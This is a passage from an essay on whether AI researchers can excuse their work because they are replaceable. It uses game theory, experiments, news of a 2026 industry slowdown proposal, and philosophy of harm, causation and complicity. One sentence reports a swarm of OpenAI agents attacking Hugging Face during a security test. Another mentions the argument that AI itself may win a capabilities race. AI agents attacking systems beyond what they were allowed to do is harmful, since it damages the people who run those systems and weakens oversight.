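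Holloway's estimate assumes there was no spying, but it still assumes that the United States built the bomb. Stalin made the Soviet project an urgent priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, which proved that such a bomb worked. Without that example, the Soviet Union might have taken much longer. So the Soviet bomb of 1949 is poor evidence that the Soviet Union would have built one by about then if the United States never had.

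Someone would probably have built the atomic bomb eventually, because scientists in at least five countries had seen that it might be possible by 1940. The date depended heavily on when each country thought its rivals would have one, and some of those estimates were years too early and others years too late. An AI company that says a competitor is six months behind may have better information than governments had in the 1940s, since it can test the competitor's products. But it usually can't see unreleased models, and fear and commercial interest both incline it to believe the competitor is close.

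Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963, when he said 15 to 25 countries might have them by 1975. Nine have them today. Sweden gave up its programme, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. Some countries could partly rely on an ally's protection instead, as the Mechanize rule would predict. Still, dozens of governments have gone without the most powerful weapon available.

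### How a belief in inevitability can come true

Suppose that two developers would each prefer a world in which neither builds a dangerous system, but that each would hate to stop alone. With invented numbers, one developer's payoffs might be:

| | The rival stops | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This developer stops** | 4 | 0 |
| **This developer races** | 3 | 2 |

A developer gets a higher payoff by stopping if its rival stops (4 rather than 3), and by racing if its rival races (2 rather than 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, in which the developers either both stop or both race. They both prefer the first, but they may end up in the second.

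Let p be the chance, in this developer's opinion, that the rival will stop. Stopping then pays 4p on average, and racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p). Stopping is better if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

A developer that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to stop will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both stop. If the rival reasons the same way, both will race, confirming each one's doubt that the other would stop.

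More rivals make this harder. Suppose that a single racing rival would spoil the benefits of stopping, and that each rival decides independently. With three rivals, a developer needs to think each one more than 87 percent likely to stop, because 0.87³ is about two thirds. With five, the threshold is 92 percent. An essay that persuades a few companies that the technology is inevitable could therefore lead every company to race.

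Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of predictions about AI. They argue that if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The belief would then be true, and a single developer may be right that its rivals will race. But developers as a group can't cite the belief as proof that they had no choice, because their choices made it true.

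If racing while the rival stops were worth 5 instead of 3, each developer would do better by racing whatever the other did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Trust would not help them stop, and they would need a penalty for racing. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of a race to build advanced AI may be the AI itself. That is a reason to favour 3. A developer who expects a lone leader to become rich and stay in control will favour 5. Much of the disagreement over a slowdown is therefore about how dangerous the technology is.

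Scientists have occasionally agreed to pause their research. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories seem to have complied, and most of the work resumed under safety rules after a conference in California in February 1975. Their field was small and they had few products to sell. The pause also lasted less than a year, so nobody had to give up much.

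### Experiments on the replacement excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they expect someone else to do the harm anyway. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave students in Germany a choice between taking €10 and letting a mouse die, or giving up the money to save it. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them. The researchers paid for the lifelong care of each mouse the students saved.

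When people decided alone, 45.9 percent took the €10. In another version, a seller in charge of a mouse could bargain with a buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they made a deal. In that version, 72.2 percent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was 75.9 percent.

The experiment doesn't isolate the replacement excuse, though people often cite its results as evidence for it. A buyer who refused might only have left the seller to trade with somebody else, but a seller who refused did save a mouse. Traders could also share the guilt, and they saw others making deals. They had ten rounds to trade, while the students deciding alone chose once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later found, in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), that the repetition seemed to matter more than the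 market.

Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech (2020) tested the excuse more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They put people into groups of eight, each group with eight mice, and everyone chose at the same time between taking money and sparing the mice. If even one person took the money, all eight mice died. About 59 percent of people in groups took the money, compared with about 46 percent of people deciding alone. Those who thought their decision was less likely to matter were more willing to take the money. A second experiment, using charity donations instead of mice, had a similar result.

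Refusing saved far fewer mice on average in the groups. If each of the other seven people had a 46 percent chance of choosing the money, all seven would refuse only about 1.3 percent of the time. A refusal would save about 0.1 of a mouse on average, compared with one mouse for someone deciding alone. Yet the share who refused fell only from 54 percent among people deciding alone to 41 percent in the groups. Most people who would refuse alone apparently also refuse when refusing will almost certainly make no difference.

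When eight people decide separately and 46 percent choose the money, between three and four mice die on average. Under the group rule, one willing person is enough to kill all eight mice, so the same eight people would almost always kill them all, even if being in a group changed nobody's behaviour. The excuse made people somewhat less moral, but the rule caused nearly all the additional deaths. Frontier AI resembles the group version to the extent that one company can create a danger for everyone.

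*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) examines when people use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Participants could benefit themselves through a selfish act. If they declined, in some cases the act would not happen, and in others another participant could do it instead. When people shared a social norm that the act was immoral, having a possible replacement made no clear difference. Without such a norm, people were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could step in.

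This matters for AI because researchers have no settled norm against building more capable models. Many admire those who do, and the excuse is probably most tempting in a field like this. A laboratory game with small stakes can't predict how a researcher will respond to a large salary, and none of these experiments can show whether the excuse is a good one. But they suggest that open criticism of a kind of work could make the excuse less tempting, even if others are still available to do it.

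### The talk of a joint slowdown in 2026

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. It asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories were describing something like the assurance game, since they did not want to slow down alone but were willing to ask for a general slowdown.

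On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He wrote this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

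Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

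Amodei does not regard the date of powerful AI as fixed, since his plan is meant to change it. But he writes that not building the technology may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". These views are compatible if one company's restraint would achieve little but joint restraint would achieve a lot. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

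The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time. They list competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Donald Trump among the obstacles.

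Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, and writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most, so rivals have a reason to distrust the proposal even if Amodei is sincere.

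On 18 September four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. According to Huamani, they object to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company deciding by itself to do so for safety.

If the court accepts this argument, the law will let a company hold back alone, which companies find hardest, but forbid the agreements with rivals that might make holding back bearable. In the assurance game, a developer needs confidence that its rivals will stop, and an agreement is the obvious way to get it. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work,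 AP reported.

Companies can reassure one another without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Outside evaluators with offices and laptops inside each company could report whether it was keeping its safety commitments. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI has joined Anthropic in promising to admit such evaluators. Companies would then have less need to guess what their rivals were doing, though evaluators in California can't tell them what a laboratory in China has decided.

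## Whether an act can harm if the harm was coming anyway

Suppose a researcher is right that somebody just as good would have done the same work at almost the same time. The replaceability argument still depends on its last two premises, that the researcher made no difference for the worse and that people who make no such difference do no wrong. Both premises depend on what it means to harm someone.

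According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, defends this view against five objections. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it more exactly. We compare how a person fares because of the event with how they fare in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, meaning the one most like ours. If W measures how well someone's life goes, then

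harm = W(without the event) − W(with the event).

This gives sensible answers in everyday cases. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg harms her, but a surgeon who cuts a patient open to remove a tumour does not harm him overall, because he would have been worse off without the operation.

### Two assassins

Two assassins fire at a politician at the same moment, and her death is overdetermined because either bullet alone would have killed her. If neither had fired, she would have lived another 30 years. If only the first assassin had stayed at home, the second bullet would still have killed her, so the first assassin made her no worse off. The same is true of the second. On the counterfactual account, neither of them harmed her, although together they deprived her of 30 years of life.

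In the preemption case, only the first assassin fires. The second would have fired a minute later if the first had not, so the first shortens the politician's life by one minute. If the second had planned to wait six months, the loss would be six months. On the counterfactual account, then, preemption does some harm, but the harm is only the time lost.

A replaceable AI researcher usually resembles the assassin with a backup. When a company hires its first choice, the runner-up goes to work somewhere else and never writes the code that the first choice writes. In overdetermination, both causes operate, as when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the same hypothesis about 3-SAT. If that result had been dangerous, either company's paper would have been enough to spread it.

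A case with a backup can also turn into one where either act is enough. Two teams published the variational autoencoder 27 days apart. The second team was a backup until it published, after which anyone who wanted the method could learn it from either paper.

The replaceability argument is harder to accept as a defence in cases of preemption, where one person acts and the backup never has to. If both assassins fire, each can point to the other and both can be blamed, but if only one fires, the other has hurt nobody. The runner-up for a job at an AI company may not even know that they came second. If having a backup clears the person who acted, then nobody is responsible for a serious harm, even when it is obvious who caused it.

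Some philosophers respond that several events can harm a person together even if none of them does so alone. The two assassins who fired harmed the politician as a pair, since she would have lived if neither had fired. *Plural harm* (2023) argues that the best-known version of this idea, by Neil Feit, is fatally flawed, and doubts that any version can handle both kinds of case well. Preemption seems especially hard to explain this way, because the pair would have to include someone who never fired.

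Others define harm by what an event causes. *What it means for an event to harm* defends one such account, in which an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off, and the comparison can be with how they were before. The politician was alive before the shot and dead after it, so the man who fired harmed her, regardless of who was on the other roof. This matches most people's reaction, but the account has its own difficulty with people who block a benefit. Someone who steals a medicine before it reaches a patient may leave the patient no worse off than the day before, but has surely harmed them.

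### Tests of causation

If harming someone means causing them to be worse off, we need a test of causation that works even when something else would have caused the same harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This test gives the wrong answer for the two assassins who fired together, because the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired.

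The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought the but-for test failed in such cases unless courts also considered whether an act was generally sufficient for the result. They held that the law should treat it as murder when someone, intending to shorten a life, does something that would normally kill and fails only because another cause of death takes its place. Parfit (1988) quotes both remarks in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft.

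In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that, according to *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001), most scholars consider an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The act must be necessary for that set to be sufficient, but it need not be necessary for the result, because another set might have produced the same result.

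To apply Wright's test, suppose an engineer named Ada writes software that keeps a large training run stable. The company releases the model, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. If Ada had declined the job, another engineer, Ben, would have written equivalent software a month later.

1. **Specify the result.** Here it is the attack on the hospital.
2. **List conditions that actually held.** They include the chips, the data, the model's design, Ada's software, the company's decision to release the model and the criminal's decision to use it.
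3. **Check that they were sufficient.** Together they were enough to bring about the attack.
4. **Remove Ada's software and keep the rest.** The training run fails and there is no model to misuse. Her software was necessary for this set, so it was a cause.
5. **Consider Ben.** He never wrote his software, so it can't belong to any set of conditions that actually held. It was not a cause.

The test also works if Ada and Ben had both written such software and the company had run the two programs side by side. Removing Ada's program from the full list would leave Ben's, which was enough. But each program is necessary to a smaller set that leaves out the other, so both were causes.

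Including Ben's readiness to step in on the list creates a problem. His readiness meant that somebody was bound to write the software, so it seems to be a necessary element of a set that guaranteed the model. That would make Ben a cause of the attack even though he did nothing. To avoid this, the test must require that the conditions produced the result through a process that actually took place. Fumerton and Kress's subtitle distinguishes this causal sufficiency from lawful sufficiency, where the conditions and the laws of nature merely guarantee the result. But a test that relies on causal sufficiency already uses part of the idea it was supposed to explain.

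Wright's test also counts many parties as causes, including the inventors of the transformer, the company that made the chips and the electricity supplier. Courts narrow the list in other ways, for instance by asking what a defendant could have foreseen. So the test is good evidence against the claim that replaceable people don't cause anything, but we can't use it to determine how much responsibility Ada bears.

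### Causing a harm and making things worse

Defenders of the counterfactual account can agree that Ada helped cause the attack and still ask what her refusal would have achieved for the hospital's patients. If Ben's software would have led to an equally damaging attack a month later, her refusal would have delayed the harm by a month. That delay may be the only thing about the attack that matters when Ada is deciding whether to take the job.

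The moral philosopher Derek Parfit took this position in his 1988 draft. He imagines that two men shoot him at the same moment, and says it doesn't matter morally whether each of them killed him. In his view, killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life, and neither man shortened his, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway.

Parfit argues that causing a death in a particular way isn't enough for killing, using the case of a traveller about to cross a desert. One enemy poisons the traveller's water bottle, and another punctures it, so the traveller dies of thirst. The second enemy certainly caused the death by thirst, but if changing when and how someone dies were enough for killing, every doctor who saved a life would be a killer, because the patient eventually dies of something else.

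Parfit thought the two gunmen could still deserve blame. He distinguished what is objectively right, given all the facts, from what is subjectively right, given what a person has reason to believe. If neither man knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was ending a life, so both acted wrongly in the subjective sense and deserve blame. If they had agreed in advance to shoot, the agreement itself was wrong, because at that stage neither would have fired without the other. The replaceability argument is strongest if each man independently knew that the other was about to fire. Even then, Parfit thought they might deserve blame for their motives.

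The case of prior agreement resembles the founding of an AI company. If none of the founders would have started without the rest, each one's agreement was necessary at the start, even though each can say later that the others would have carried on anyway.

Causation probably matters more when people look back than when they decide what to do. A hospital seeking compensation needs to know who caused the damage, whereas a job applicant needs to know what would change if they refused. The reply therefore works better as advice to someone still deciding than as an excuse afterwards, unless making a difference is the only thing that matters morally. People who think that participation matters in itself, such as the philosopher Christopher Kutz, deny that it is.

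### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if the scientist refuses. Glover points out that there will always be somebody willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer, so the excuse, if it is good, would seem to cover almost any wicked job.

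Glover thinks it is no reply to ask what would happen if everyone acted that way, for a reason he takes from the philosopher David Lyons. A full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. The question is then what would happen if every scientist who was certain to be replaced accepted such work, and the answer is still that each acceptance changes nothing.

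Glover has a better answer to people who say their contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one plate of beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts about stealing a whole plate, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that an imperceptible harm counts as a fraction of a noticeable one, so if it takes 100 acts to do noticeable damage, each act does a hundredth of it.

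This principle of divisibility can make small effects on the date of a technology look much larger. If an average researcher in a company of 1,000 speeds up a year's progress by about five hours, and an event that makes a million people ill therefore happens five hours earlier, the total is about 570 years of illness. But the principle doesn't show that someone who would have been perfectly replaced did any harm. If a bandit steals beans that another bandit would have taken anyway, he has not increased the villagers' hunger by even a hundredth of a plate.

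Glover relies on side effects for that case. The scientist could do something useful instead, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Colleagues may think better of weapons research if someone they respect joins it, and worse of it if that person publicly refuses. A scientist who refuses can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive their employer every day, and that habit may spread to the rest of their life.

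Some side effects build on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a falling currency, confidence drops and more people sell. Refusals could work similarly, each making the next a little easier. Bartling and Özdemir's experiments on selfish behaviour give this some support, because people used the excuse less when they shared a norm against the act.

Glover concedes that side effects won't always be enough to make taking the job wrong. An obscure scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of other work might be justified in accepting it. Many people would still refuse on the principle, associated with the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me. Glover admires people who live by this, but thinks they sometimes put their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare.

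### What a group does together

In 1984 Parfit tried to explain why a person might act wrongly without making anybody noticeably worse off. His essay *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* includes the case of the Harmless Torturers. At first, each of 1,000 torturers had one victim and turned a switch 1,000 times, until the pain was severe. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the 1,000 victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

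One way to condemn the torturers is to divide the total harm equally among them. Parfit rejected this because equal shares can be badly misleading. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Each person's share is five lives, but the fifth person would have done more good by saving one life elsewhere.

Parfit argued instead that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, the two gunmen who shoot at the same moment act wrongly together. To exclude bystanders, he defined the relevant group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

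This definition works badly for a replaceable researcher. Suppose 50 other people could and would have done the same work. The smallest group that could have prevented the harm then contains all 51 people, including the 50 who did nothing. If we leave those 50 out, the group has one member, whose refusal would have prevented nothing. So either people who never worked on the project took part in a wrong, or the appeal to a group doesn't show that the one person who did the work acted wrongly.

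The philosopher Frank Jackson asked which group counts. A researcher belongs to a team, a company, an industry and the set of everyone with the same skills, and these groups had different choices. Jackson also argued, in *Group Morality* (1987), that a group can act wrongly even though each member does the best they can, given what the others are doing. If he is right, showing that the AI industry ought to slow down doesn't show that any particular employee ought to leave.

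Parfit changed his mind and acknowledged a large debt to Jackson's paper. In the 1988 draft he wrote of his earlier argument, "I now believe that the mistake was mine." He now thought that to decide who belongs to a harmful group, we first have to know whose acts have real effects, however small. Once we know that, we can condemn those acts for their own effects, without appealing to the group.

Parfit supports this with the story of a torturer's nephew, who uses the machines while visiting on a holiday. They are already half switched on, either because other torturers have pressed their buttons or because lightning has caused a short circuit. Pressing the nephew's button affects the victims in the same way in both cases. Parfit thinks it is equally wrong in both, so the presence of other wrongdoers can't be what makes it wrong.

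The group's choices still affect what each member should do. If the harm stops only when everyone refuses, one person's refusal may achieve nothing, but it may also require no sacrifice. Parfit thought that people in that position should refuse if there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. If refusing alone would mean a sacrifice, such as a lost career, they have to estimate how likely the others are to join them, as the companies do in the assurance game.

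### Small chances of a large effect

Few researchers know for certain that their work makes no difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that uncertainty is enough to condemn many acts that probably do no harm. He supposes that a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on the next order, but there is a 1 in 25 chance that a purchase leads to the suffering of 25 more birds. The expected harm is

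(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken.

The expected effect is the same as if the butcher ordered one new chicken for every one sold. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a crate of 100 instead of 25 would make the chance of triggering an order four times smaller and the effect four times larger.

Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on how many people buy a chicken that day, not on whether that customer is the 25th. If exactly 75 people buy one, any of them could have prevented the third order by staying away. If 67 people buy one, none of them could have prevented an order, not even the 50th, because the next customer would have triggered the second order instead. Likewise, in cases of preemption, we need to know who was next in line as well as who completed the breakthrough.

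Kagan accepts that his argument doesn't apply to someone who has perfect information. He imagines being given proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. His own purchase would then have no effect on the number of birds that suffer, and he sees no objection to it based on its consequences, apart from any influence on other people. A researcher who was certain of being perfectly replaced would be in the same position. Kagan's argument applies to AI researchers because they don't have that certainty.

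Mark Budolfson argues that Kagan's calculation can be wrong even without a phone call. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2019) replies to Kagan and several others who appeal to expected consequences. Supply chains contain buffers, such as stock that shops throw away, which can absorb a small change in demand. If people know that a buffer is large, the chance that one purchase will affect production may be far below one divided by the number of chickens per order.

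AI companies have buffers too. Suppose a company decides on the first of each month whether to release a model, and one engineer's work gets the model finished a day sooner. If the model is equally likely to be finished on any day of the month, that day has about a 1 in 30 chance of bringing the release forward by a month, or one day on average. But if managers always leave enough slack that models are finished between 5 and 15 days before the decision, saving a day never changes the release date.

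The post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that buffers don't create a difference between what individuals should do and what groups should do. If a buffer is so large that a whole group could change its behaviour without affecting anything, then the group has no more reason to change than each of its members has. This is a good defence of Kagan's general approach, but it doesn't show that his estimate is right in a particular case. Someone who knows that a project has a month of slack should still take that into account.

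### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks some acts matter even if they have no chance of making a difference on their own. She often uses another of Parfit's examples. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart to be shared equally among 10,000 thirsty men lying in a desert. One pint adds only a drop to each man's drink, too little for him to feel.

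Kagan denies that such cases exist. Suppose a torture victim feels no pain with no switches on and terrible pain with 1,000 on. If we ask after each switch whether it hurts, the answer must change at some point. So at least one switch makes a difference that the victim can feel, and the calculation used for the chickens applies again. The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap of sand, in which adding a single grain never seems to turn a few grains into a heap. People who doubt that a sharp line separates heaps from non-heaps may also doubt that one separates pain from no pain.

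Nefsky's own solution separates helping from making a difference. She observes in *Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky 2016) that voters often see their vote as real progress towards an outcome without imagining that it will decide the election. On her account, an act can help bring about an outcome if it could be part of the cause and if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Pouring in a pint meets both conditions as long as the cart might not get enough water.

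The second condition rules out useless contributions. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) describes two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by puts in five dollars and another puts in ten, which together buy three bars. A third has only a quarter. Adding it to the machine wouldn't help, because $15.25 still buys only three bars.

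She also separates open cases, where the outcome still depends on what people do, from closed ones, where it is already settled. If a billionaire has a machine that will fill the water cart whatever anyone pours in, adding a pint no longer helps. Nefsky treats a weapons scientist who is certain to be replaced as a closed case, and says explaining why the scientist should refuse is a different problem. Her account therefore can't be used to condemn someone whose replacement is guaranteed.

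*What Is the Point of Helping?*, by James Fanciullo, questions whether helping in her sense gives anyone a reason to act. If the men will be just as thirsty without a particular pint, it is hard to say what adding it does for them. The objection is less damaging when people don't know whether their act will make a difference, as is usual in AI. In that case, the expected harm also gives them a reason.

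### A contributor who is 90 percent sure of being replaced

Suppose a researcher's work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing forward by one year an event that will make a million people seriously ill. If that happens, each of them loses a year of good health. Counting every lost year in full, although the value of a change in date is itself disputed, the expected loss is

(1/10,000) × 1,000,000 = 100 years of health.

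The work will almost certainly have no such effect, but the expected loss is as large as if the researcher were certain to make 100 people ill for a year.

This assumes that nobody else would have stepped in. If the researcher is 90 percent sure that someone else would have had exactly the same effect at the same time, the expected loss falls to 10 years. At 99 percent it falls to one year, and at 100 percent to zero. The views then differ as follows.

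| View | If 90% sure of being replaced | If certain of being replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm | A 1 in 100,000 chance of harming a million people | Harms nobody |
| Causal harm, with Wright's test | Harms them if the work helps cause the event and leaves them worse off than before | The same |
| Glover's view | Expected loss of 10 years, plus side effects | Only side effects count |
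| Parfit's 1984 view | May be wrong as part of what a group does | The same, if we can say who is in the group |
| Parfit's 1988 view and Kagan's | Expected loss of 10 years, to weigh against the benefits | No objection based on the effects |
| Budolfson's objection | Possibly far less than 10 years, if the project has slack | No expected loss |
| Nefsky's view | The work could help cause the harm, which is a reason to refuse | Her account gives no such reason |

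A 90 percent chance of replacement reduces the benefits of the work as well as the harms. If the researcher's model would also save an expected 40 years of health, the substitute's model would probably have saved them too. The net expected loss falls from 60 years to six, so the decision matters less, but the work still does more harm than good. Replacement can also give more weight to the researcher's personal stakes, such as a badly needed salary, though an impartial calculation would include what the job was worth to the runner-up.

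The result depends heavily on whether 90 percent is right. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey apparently overestimated their chance of being scooped. If AI researchers also overestimate how replaceable they are, and the true chance is 70 percent, the expected loss is 30 years instead of 10.

Multiplying the two chances also assumes they are unrelated, but the researchers who matter most are probably the hardest to replace. Suppose one researcher in 10,000 has the idea that brings the event forward. Suppose also that this person has only a 30 percent chance of being replaced, while nearly everyone else is certain to be. Almost all 10,000 could then correctly call themselves replaceable, but for someone who doesn't yet know whether they will have that idea, the expected loss is 70 years.

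## Complicity without making a difference

A researcher who is certain of being replaced can't reduce the expected harm by refusing, except through side effects. Many people would still object to the researcher taking part. Theories of complicity try to explain this objection in terms of what connects a person to a wrong that others carry out.

### The airmen over Dresden

In February 1945 British and American aircraft bombed Dresden and set off a firestorm. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (first published in 2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2010) describes everyone who took part as implicated in the firestorm. He considers the raids inhumane and militarily worthless. About 8,000 airmen flew in them, and he uses a figure of 35,000 deaths, though a commission of historians later concluded that at most 25,000 people died. Kutz argues that there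 were so many aircraft that no ordinary crew member made a difference, and that each could truthfully tell a survivor that the suffering would have been as great without him.

Kutz thinks the airman is still accountable. Under his complicity principle, people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for what the group does together, "independently of the actual difference I make". The airman's intention to do his part in a joint project connects him to the deaths, and a navigator who never touched a bomb had that intention too. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, describes an airman who says he doesn't care what happened because he had no effect on the number killed, to show why the principle is appealing. Most people would find him morally defective. But that reaction may only mean that indifference would be shameful, which is a weaker claim than that he is accountable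 for every death.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin question whether the airmen made no difference. They point out that in ordinary bombing each crew usually kills some people whom no other crew would have killed. A firestorm may be different, but no airman could have relied on one when he took off.

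Under Kutz's principle, an engineer who sets out to help build a company's next model is accountable for any wrong the company does in building it, even if refusing would have delayed the model by only five hours. The principle doesn't determine how severely anyone should blame the engineer. It also depends on the engineer's intention, so someone could object that they only took the job for the salary. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would remove this excuse by blaming people who knowingly participate, whether or not they succeed in contributing anything.

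### Whether an accomplice must cause anything

Gardner (2007) argued in *Complicity and Causality* that nobody can take part in another person's wrong without helping to cause it. He distinguished principals, who commit a wrong themselves, from accomplices, who make their difference through what a principal does. Somebody who lends a burglar a crowbar is an accomplice if the burglar uses it, even if the burglar could have got in without it. If the burglar doesn't use it, the lender has only tried to help.

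Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replied that someone who supplies a spare set of tools is an accomplice even if the burglar never needs them. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, supports this view because it covers anyone who "aids or agrees or attempts to aid" a crime. Kutz had in mind the government lawyers who wrote memos from 2002 arguing that anti-torture laws did not protect certain detainees. Officials were so determined that many abuses would probably have happened without the lawyers' approval, and some may have happened before the lawyers gave it. Kutz still considers the lawyers complicit, because help of that kind might have made a difference.

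This disagreement affects few AI researchers, since their code usually ends up in the model. By Wright's test, that code is a cause of what the model does, even if someone else would have written it. Kutz and Gardner would disagree about researchers whose work goes unused. If a company has two teams build rival training systems and uses only one system, both teams took part in the project, but the losing team may have contributed nothing to the model.

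Gardner also directly answered the replaceability argument, which he called the "arms dealer" defence. He accepted that a dealer who makes a sale may prevent a competitor from making a similar one. But he denied that the two sales cancel out, because the dealer has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't for his competitors'. Gardner thought the dealer could cite the competitor's lost sale as a justification only if he made his own sale in order to prevent it.

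Gardner thinks motive matters a great deal even when the victims face the same weapons either way, because to justify an act is to show that one did it for a good enough reason. A vandal who smashes a car window for fun, and happens to save an overheating child, can't claim the rescue as a justification. On this view, a researcher who joined a frontier company out of curiosity can't defend the choice by pointing to the person who would otherwise have had the job, though someone who joined to keep out a reckless candidate could try. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks only consequences matter, because Gardner assumes that each of us has a special relationship to our own acts.

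### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin don't require a shared intention or a joint act. Contributing knowingly to someone else's wrong is enough, and the contribution need only be potential. According to Lepora and Goodin, how blameworthy an act of complicity is depends on four factors:

1. how bad the principal wrongdoing is;
2. whether, and how far, the contributor is responsible for having contributed;
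3. how much the act contributed, or might have contributed, to the wrongdoing;
4. how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purposes.

Responsibility has three conditions. The contributor must act voluntarily, must know (or should know) that the act could contribute, and must know or be in a position to know that what it contributes to is wrong. If any of these is missing, the contributor bears no blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't to blame for it.

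The size of a contribution to a wrong depends on how central it is, how close it is to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether anyone can reverse its effects, when it happens, whether the contributor helped make the plan, and how far they adjust to what the others are doing. Lepora and Goodin compare two scientists working on a nuclear bomb. One helps form the plan, and the other is paid to do a technical job to someone else's specification. Both are complicit, but they contribute in very different ways.

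Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the framework as an equation:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

where R is responsibility, B is the badness of the wrong, C is the contribution and S is the shared purpose.

Replaceability matters mainly through centrality. To measure centrality, Lepora and Goodin list the ways the wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and find the share in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a dangerous model will need one researcher's method, a 30 percent chance that it will use a rival's, and a 20 percent chance that a company will build it with older methods and more chips. The researcher's centrality is then 0.5. A better rival would lower that number without changing how bad the wrong is, what the researcher knows or what the researcher aims to do.

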